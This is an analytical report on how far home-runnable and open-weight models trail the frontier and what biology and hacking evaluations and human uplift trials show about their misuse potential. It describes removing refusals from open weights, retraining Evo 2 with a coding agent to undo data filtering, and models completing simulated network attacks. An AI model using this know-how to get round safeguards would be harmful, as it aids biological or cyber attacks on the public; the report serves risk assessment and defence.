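In August 2025, Epoch AI compared models that fit on a single RTX 5090 with the best models of any size. It used two tests of knowledge and reasoning, an index of several benchmarks, and a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The single-GPU models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 53 on the index that July, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, released nearly eight months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks.

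Epoch's capability scores allow a rough update. In February 2026, the version of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B that Alibaba runs on its own servers scored 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). This puts the home model 10 to 12 months behind, though the margin of error on Qwen's score would allow anything from about six months to a little over a year. A 4-bit copy on a gaming card might also do slightly worse than Alibaba's version.

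In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk about local AI, Osman (2026) expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, or around the end of 2027. This implies a longer lag. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so home computers would then be about two years behind. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures unless small models' benchmark scores overstate their usefulness or progress in shrinking models slows down. A reasonable estimate of the lag seems to be about a year, and possibly more in practice, though the evidence is much thinner than it is for the largest open models.

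### Whether the lag is stable

Neither lag is fixed, and estimates for the largest open models show no steady trend. Epoch's average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking was shorter than in 2025, when it was between six and ten months, but Epoch's October figure is near the top of AISI's new range. By Raschka's count, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026.

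A single release can look like a trend. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat leading American ones at one kind of coding. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month American lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

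Doubleword's *Prediction* (June 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag behind the frontier on one index and projected that it would reach zero on December 3. Doubleword did not trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which put open models about 4.4 months behind. But the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla, which favours open AI, does not predict this, and notes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

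Alexander expects the lag to stay at six months, as it has for several years. That depends on a few companies continuing to give away expensive models, and they could stop at any time.

### What a fixed lag means for people at home

Suppose that home computers stay a fixed time *L* behind the frontier. If the frontier's capability at time *t* is *F*(*t*), capability at home is

*H*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*).

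The models that home computers can run then improve as fast as frontier models did a time *L* earlier. If the lag is one year, a home computer in December 2026 could run a model that matches GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7 on Epoch's index, about nine points above the Qwen model from February.

The frontier has since moved quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which was above the earlier trend. If the lag remained a year, home computers would reach that level in November 2027, gaining 20 points in about a year.

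The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In February 2026 the Qwen model was about 12 points below the best closed model. A home model that matched GPT-5.2 in late 2026 would be 20 points below Fable 5.2, though still only a year behind. Mowshowitz writes that the largest open models trail by fewer months than they used to, but that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in each month.

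Whether the gap in ability or the lag in time matters depends on the danger. If protection relies on defenders having better models than attackers, a wider gap in ability helps. If an attack needs only a certain level of ability and there are no other obstacles, the lag only delays when people will have that ability at home.

Home models could also stop keeping pace with the frontier. A 15 GB file can store only so many facts, so small models may stop improving in fields that require a lot of specialized knowledge, even if they continue to improve at reasoning. Looking things up online would partly make up for this, and future home computers may have more memory.

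## Tests of the models themselves in biology and hacking

A general index of ability is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, so researchers test those skills directly. They give a model questions or tasks and grade its work, with no human user involved. By late 2026 the best closed models far outscored virologists on written virology questions, and the leading open-weight models were probably a few months behind. In hacking, an open-weight model had completed a simulated attack on a small company network, but only once in ten attempts. Nearly all the open-weight models in these tests are too large for an ordinary home computer.

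### Written questions about virology

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, made the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to its *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. SecureBio kept 322 after reviewing the questions and trying them on non-experts, and 221 of those include an image. The questions are practical, and focus especially on why an experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material, so the test covers skills that a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both need, not knowledge of weapons.

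In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, eWeek reported. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access, and o3 outscored 94% of them. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download, scored 38.6%, also well above the experts' average. R1 cannot process images, so its score presumably covers only the text questions and isn't strictly comparable with o3's. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that the top score on the text questions had more than quadrupled since November 2022.

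Scores have kept rising. GPT-5.5 reached 52% in April 2026 and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only one other model SecureBio had tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that before. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI's November model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It also scored about 61% on a revised version that makes shortcuts harder, so clever guessing probably doesn't explain the result.

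These models can now give written troubleshooting advice that once required access to a specialist. The results don't show that they are better virologists than the experts. The experts answered about a fifth of the questions correctly and still run experiments for a living, so the VCT measures only part of what makes them competent in a laboratory.

The 2026 evidence on open models is less direct. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open models in capability. If that gap holds on the VCT, the best open model in November 2026 would score around 54%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in June. A home model a year behind the frontier would score between o3's 43.8% and GPT-5.5's 52%. The estimate for home models is less certain, because small models may lag further in specialized knowledge.

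### OpenAI's worst-case study of its own open model

Testing a model as its developer releases it can miss what a skilled attacker could turn it into. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure this for gpt-oss by training the model to be as dangerous as the company could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered model did worse than o3, which was below "High", the risk level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards. In biology, gpt-oss might add slightly to the capabilities already available from other open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

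o3 was the same model that outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT. OpenAI did not regard that as enough for a "High" rating, which is another reason not to equate test scores with danger.

The finding about gpt-oss probably still holds, although better tools or training methods might get more out of the same weights. But it no longer justifies confidence about open models in general. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, roughly matches GPT-5.2, a model eight months newer than o3. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro followed. Even the Qwen model that fits on a gaming card came close to o3 on Epoch's general index. These results don't prove that a deliberately altered GLM-5.2 would reach "High" in biology, but the 2025 study can't rule it out. Developers would need to repeat the study for each new model.

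### Government and independent tests of open models

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind leading American models. By the following summer, the gap in science was small. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.5% on a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, while three leading closed models scored between 79% and 83%. All five scored above 90% on an older set of graduate-level science questions, too close to the maximum to distinguish them.

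A biology benchmark from Vals AI, a company that tests models, showed a wider gap. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each had 56 incorrect attempts, Kimi K3 had 74 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 87. Kimi did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 78, but Vals AI counts refusals as incorrect, so a model that refuses more often can look less able than it is.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. The model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the longer technical tasks that did not state one. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more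 often than American ones. How often a model refuses evidently depends a good deal on how testers word the request.

SecureBio's BioTIER test measures refusal more systematically. Specialists wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Of the 52 models tested, the most cautious refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, so open models don't need their low refusal rate to be useful to ordinary scientists.

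Companies can also change a closed model's safeguards quickly. Google raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate by almost 30% in the three months when SecureBio was finishing its study, although two other companies' models became less cautious over the same period. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off, refused only 2.1% of one group of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

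CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on what a user could get from the model, because people who hold the weights can remove refusals. Its biology test graded how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct, so a model that never refuses but is usually wrong would look more dangerous than one that refuses half the time but is always right.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

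Since refusals are easy to remove, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Researchers have measured the effect in Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organization GovAI, examines how well this protection lasts. One of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to help retrain Evo 2 on the kind of material its developers had left out. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Specialists had earlier taken several weeks to get a similar result, but they didn't have some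 of the published code that was available for the later attempt.

Retraining partly undid the filtering. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next item in a sequence better. Guessing at random among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4, and perfect prediction gives 1. Evo 2 started at 3.61 on the viruses used for retraining, only a little better than guessing, which suggests that the filtering had worked. Retraining brought this down to 2.44. On viruses the model had not seen, perplexity fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Designing a working virus is also much harder than predicting viral DNA. The team judged the risk to be low because other public models already perform better than the retrained one.

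Filtering can slow people down without stopping them if the missing data are public and the weights are open. Righetti and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on filtering alone and that governments should restrict access to especially dangerous new datasets. Filtering a chatbot's training data is also limited because a user can give the chatbot a document to read. The chatbot would then have the facts, though perhaps not the understanding that comes from training on a whole field.

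### Coding agents and specialized biology models

People who study biological risk used to divide AI into two groups. Chatbots might "raise the floor" by helping novices do what experts already could, while specialized models of proteins and genomes might "raise the ceiling" by helping experts do something new. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents blur the division. An agent can run the specialized models for someone who doesn't know how and help an expert try many more designs. It may also help people alter such models, as in the Evo 2 case, or build new ones.

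SecureBio has tested the last of these abilities by giving agents scientific papers about biological AI tools and asking them to reproduce the tools. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the published performance on average. On the same test, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards recovered 78% to 107%, depending on the task.

But programming may not be the main obstacle. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, cost about $1 million to train, while the experimental data it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to gather. Better programming helps little when a harmful capability depends on data that nobody has collected. Righetti and colleagues are unsure how often this is the case and expect it to vary between problems in biology.

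The agents in these experiments were closed models, which their developers can monitor. The largest open models may reach the same level of skill within several months, and models that run on personal hardware perhaps in a year or more.

### Judgement in the laboratory

*LifeSciBench* (June 2026) tests practical research work, such as deciding what to do with a puzzling result, rather than the ability to answer well-posed questions. It has 750 tasks, each graded against an expert's checklist. The best of five models, the specialized GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and 171 tasks were passed by none of the models.

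In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that require an agent to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, built the tasks from real experiments. The data include microscope images, images of culture plates and instrument readings, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, the benchmark uses such data because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss.

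In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested AI agents on the next step, choosing which experiment to do. Their company, Gamow Labs, took 20 decisions from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the evidence the scientists had at the time and had to commit to a course of action. Biologists checked the tasks, and the company graded the answers against 406 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

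GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. The agents met 47% of the criteria that required them to interpret what something was, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

The researchers then chose five decisions that every agent had got wrong and, for each, gave GPT-6 Astra one extra sentence pointing it to evidence it already had. These sentences contained neither the answer nor any new biology. The model got all five right, so it had the relevant knowledge but had not used it. In one case its score rose from 4 out of 20 to 15 out of 20.

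The study is small. Each agent attempted each task once, and so did GPT-6 Astra with each hint. Gamow Labs also sells data for improving AI in this area, so it benefits from showing room for improvement. It did not test the leading Chinese open models. Still, the result with the hints suggests that experienced biologists would gain most from current models, because they can often tell where to look and could supply the missing sentence, while novices usually couldn't. Three SecureBio scientists reached a similar view after conversations with GPT-5.5 with its biology filters off. They thought its guarded answers probably did little for novices but might help experienced people.

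The tasks in LabBench were also research problems with no established solution. Repeating published work may require less of this kind of judgement, so a model that scores low on LabBench might still help with it.

### Hacking scores

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology, because both the test and real hacking take place on computers. The simplest tests use capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles like those in hacking competitions. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long sequence of steps by itself.

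The table gives results from CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 and from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Competition challenges solved | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 32% (estimated) | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39% | 21% | 11 |
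| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 32% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 48% | 38% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 71% | 41% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 66% | 57% | – |
| Most capable American models | Closed | – | – | 28.5 |

The gap between open and closed models is larger for the hardest attacks than the averages suggest. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, which would let an attacker hijack the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks.

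The 32-step attack targets a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and had already given it network access.

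A success rate of one in ten could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Repeated attempts are also cheap. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Against a real company, though, each failed attempt might alert someone and make later attempts harder.

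Open models appear to be particularly weak at finishing long attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but solved none of the long scenarios it was set. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 similarly kept pace with a stronger closed model until the eleventh step and then stalled. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. General progress in AI agents would fix the second problem even if nobody trained a model to hack.

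Some developers do train models to find and exploit security flaws. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at this that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time to test the model with selected security partners and then released the weights under a permissive licence. Many organizations take much longer than two weeks to repair their systems.

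GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would take up about 160 GB at 4 bits each. That is too much for a gaming computer, but an expensive workstation could hold it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and would need about 1,400 GB.

The two government institutes tested the leading open models, not those that fit on a home computer. As a rough estimate, a home model a year behind the frontier in December 2026 would be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Opus 4.5 completed about 11 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, similar to GLM-5.2. This estimate probably overstates the home model's ability, since small models tend to do better on short benchmark questions than on long tasks.

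### Reading low scores and high scores

A low score shows only the least that a model can do, because the testers may not have found the best way to use it. The clearest example is the LabBench hints, where a single sentence turned five failures into successes. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Limits on time, computation and the number of attempts can also lower scores, as can refusals, which CAISI left in place when it measured what open models could do.

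This uncertainty lasts longer for open weights. People can keep retraining a released model and building better tools around it for years, so a test at release may underestimate what the model will be able to do later. A reassuring result therefore needs a margin of safety, which OpenAI's worst-case study tried to provide.

A high score does not establish a minimum for the harm that someone could do with the model. In biology, the person would have to notice a problem, describe it accurately and recognize bad advice, as well as obtain materials and do the physical work. A written test supplies a clear question and leaves out the other steps. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that bad advice was common until recently.

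Companies nevertheless rely heavily on questions that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These questions allow comparisons between companies and over time. But Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's own effort to go beyond testing whether a model knows biology and test whether it meaningfully expands people's ability to cause harm.

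The simulated network in the hacking test had no defensive software and no staff watching for intruders, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. The network's designers also made sure that a route to the final step existed, which a real attacker can't assume. The score measures how many steps the model completed, so it doesn't show how much damage the last one would cause.

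## Controlled trials of people using AI for biology

A model can outscore virologists on a written test without being much use to an untrained person. Researchers measure how useful it is by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing how they do. In the largest laboratory trial, held in mid-2025, AI made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the main sequence of tasks, though it probably helped a little with some of the steps. In a study that used much the same models but was done entirely on computers, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy.

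The first such comparisons, in 2024, dealt only with planning. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating a biological threat. Those with access to GPT-4 gave at most slightly more accurate answers, and the difference could have been due to chance. RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarizes both studies. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

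### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

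The trial randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group without it. Both groups could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube. The AI group could also use any frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Firewalls blocked the other group's access to AI, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone received four hours of general training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

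Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what result to reach but not how to reach it. Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together these model making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a relatively safe virus that cannot replicate by itself. The scientists who graded the samples didn't know which group each came from. The team had registered its main measure in advance, so it could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

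That measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. For a yes-or-no outcome like this, researchers call the uplift ratio a risk ratio, a term from medicine:

risk ratio = (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79.

A value below 1 means that the AI group did worse. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
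|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the team compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one result of that strength could easily occur by chance. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

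### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so different outcomes for a few participants could have reversed the result. If two more people had succeeded with AI and two fewer without it, the risk ratio would have been about 2 instead of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might plausibly have cut the success rate to about a quarter, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between.

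The team had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, which surprised many experts, but it is consistent with either a moderate benefit or none.

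Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices could do a task without AI, about 14 could do it with AI. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The team added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure registered in advance.

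The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps come in sequence, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, and the 21 results are not independent. In a statistical model that accounted for the sequence, the probability of a benefit was still between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. It seems that AI helped people get started and get further, but didn't consistently help them finish within eight weeks.

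Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, the AI users lowered their opinion of AI's help, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Heavy users of AI were no more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells. Extra use may still have helped, since people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

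Successes were concentrated in a few people. In the internet-only group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If these successes had been independent, about 2% would have done both, but 6.6% did both and also grew the cells. Multiplying the success rates for each step can therefore badly underestimate how many people complete all of them.

About one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks without AI or a teacher. People had previously disagreed a great deal about this baseline, according to Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writing for METR, an organization that tests AI models. The rate does not measure a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, and the organizers had simplified some of the work. But a real attacker could take longer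 than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which the rules allowed.

### Similar models, with no laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without scientific or technical backgrounds answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one long task either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which the Active Site participants could also use.

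The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success,

odds = chance of success / chance of failure.

At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which corresponds to 18% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues put accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. That is a risk ratio of about 3.4, compared with Active Site's 1.42. Even at the low end of the 95% interval, an odds ratio of 2.63, accuracy would have more than doubled.

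On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts averaged 22%. On a related test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but not on the fourth, which covered molecular biology. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these scores don't show that AI turned novices into experts.

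The AI alone often did better than novices using it. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices could choose among several models but often couldn't tell which answer was right, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers. Those who deferred to the AI more tended to score higher. People using AI did beat the best model alone on one very hard set of questions, 28% to 21%.

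AI showed no benefit in one task, a long virology exercise. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that could be chance. The organizers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of AI's advantage because participants didn't need to search for the information. This result is less reliable than the others because the instructions to participants contained mistakes and the models refused some requests.

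### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

The two studies used much the same models, so more capable models can't explain the difference in results, but the participants had different tasks. Someone who copies a correct answer from a model gets full marks on a written test without understanding it, whereas in a laboratory they also have to do the practical steps that the test leaves out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also takes the two studies to indicate that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

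Many people took the Active Site result as evidence that tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words) is important. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tested that explanation by reviewing the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which began with a decision that participants could make entirely at a computer.

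In the original analysis, 56 people appeared to have made this decision correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work seemed to be the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many participants had requested both the right supplies and wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who had requested anything, 27 worked from a wrong choice in their last attempt, and four more chose correctly but used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

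The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56). Some of the failures happened because the models had often recommended the wrong choice.

If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan despite the bad advice were probably more careful or able than the rest. Good advice also would not have removed the practical obstacles, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

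Models released in 2026 avoid several of the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and they handle badly worded requests better. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit. It would also have to measure whether people follow the better advice, because replaying old questions to new models can't show this. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models.

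### A larger planning trial in 2026

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested planning again, with far more people than the 2024 studies. Amazon and the research company Nemesys Insights ran the trial with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, compared with 15 teams in RAND's study. About 140 of the participants worked on biology. They had taken some relevant courses but had not finished a degree in the subject.

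Some participants planned without AI on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Others had AI from the start or never had it. This let the researchers measure separately whether a model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The model was unnamed and had not yet been released.

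The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if, on at least one measure of plan quality, it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas, and only the radiological scenario met the standard. Amazon changed the model before wider release, and a repeat of the test no longer showed uplift above the threshold.

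This agrees with the 2024 studies for biology, but a model could fall short of the standard and still help somewhat. The specialists rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans, compared with 69% of the chemical ones. They also estimated that an AI-assisted biology plan had, on average, about a 3% chance of causing mass casualties, though nobody carried out the plans. "Mass casualties" meant at least 100 people, so the trial provides almost no evidence about attacks near Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths.

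### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics of the Active Site trial said it had studied the wrong people. Novices need much more help than trained biologists to become dangerous, so AI would probably make some trained people dangerous first. By the time a trial of novices shows a clear risk, the more serious risk from trained people may already have existed for a while.

There is some evidence that experienced people also gain more. OpenAI's 2024 study included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a written planning task with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. The gain was large, but even the best plans had faults that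 kept them from being fully workable. The LabBench results also suggested that experienced biologists would gain most.

Novices are worth testing because there are so many of them. Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how many people could cause devastation, and AI could increase that number most by making training unnecessary. Dario Amodei suspects that trained people seldom want to commit mass murder. If he is right, untrained people make up an even larger share of those who do than their numbers alone would suggest.

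The earlier example, in which 82 of the 8,200 people willing to destroy civilization have the necessary skill, shows how the two arguments compare. If AI raised the skilled people's chance of success from 10% to 20%, about eight more of them would succeed. A rise of only 0.1 percentage points among the unskilled would also add about eight successes.

No trial of 153 novices could detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. This is a serious limitation because a trial can find no average benefit even when AI makes a rare success slightly more likely, and with a sufficiently destructive weapon, that slight increase could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Expert trials have a similar but smaller problem. Reliably detecting an increase in the success rate from 10% to 20% would take around 200 experts in each group, and few organizations could recruit that many for eight weeks of laboratory work.

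Some people, such as chemists or engineers, fall between novices and experts because they know how to do research but not in this field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI could help them bridge the gaps between disciplines. The Active Site data provide little evidence about this group. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on participants' attempts to grow cells depended on prior biology experience, but 84% of participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so experience varied little.

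The critics are right that the existing trials leave out the people most likely to succeed first, and no laboratory trial of experts using AI seems to have been published. The novice trials are still useful because they address whether AI makes dangerous skills common, which is central to whether a model on a home computer could be a black ball. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. He expects them to be harder than novice trials because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

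### Closed models as a stand-in for local ones

Participants in the Active Site and Zhang trials used closed models, and nobody has done an equivalent trial with models running on people's own computers. The Active Site result is still relevant because the companies' safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, were turned off. This made the closed models more like open-weight ones, although their training may still have made them refuse some requests.

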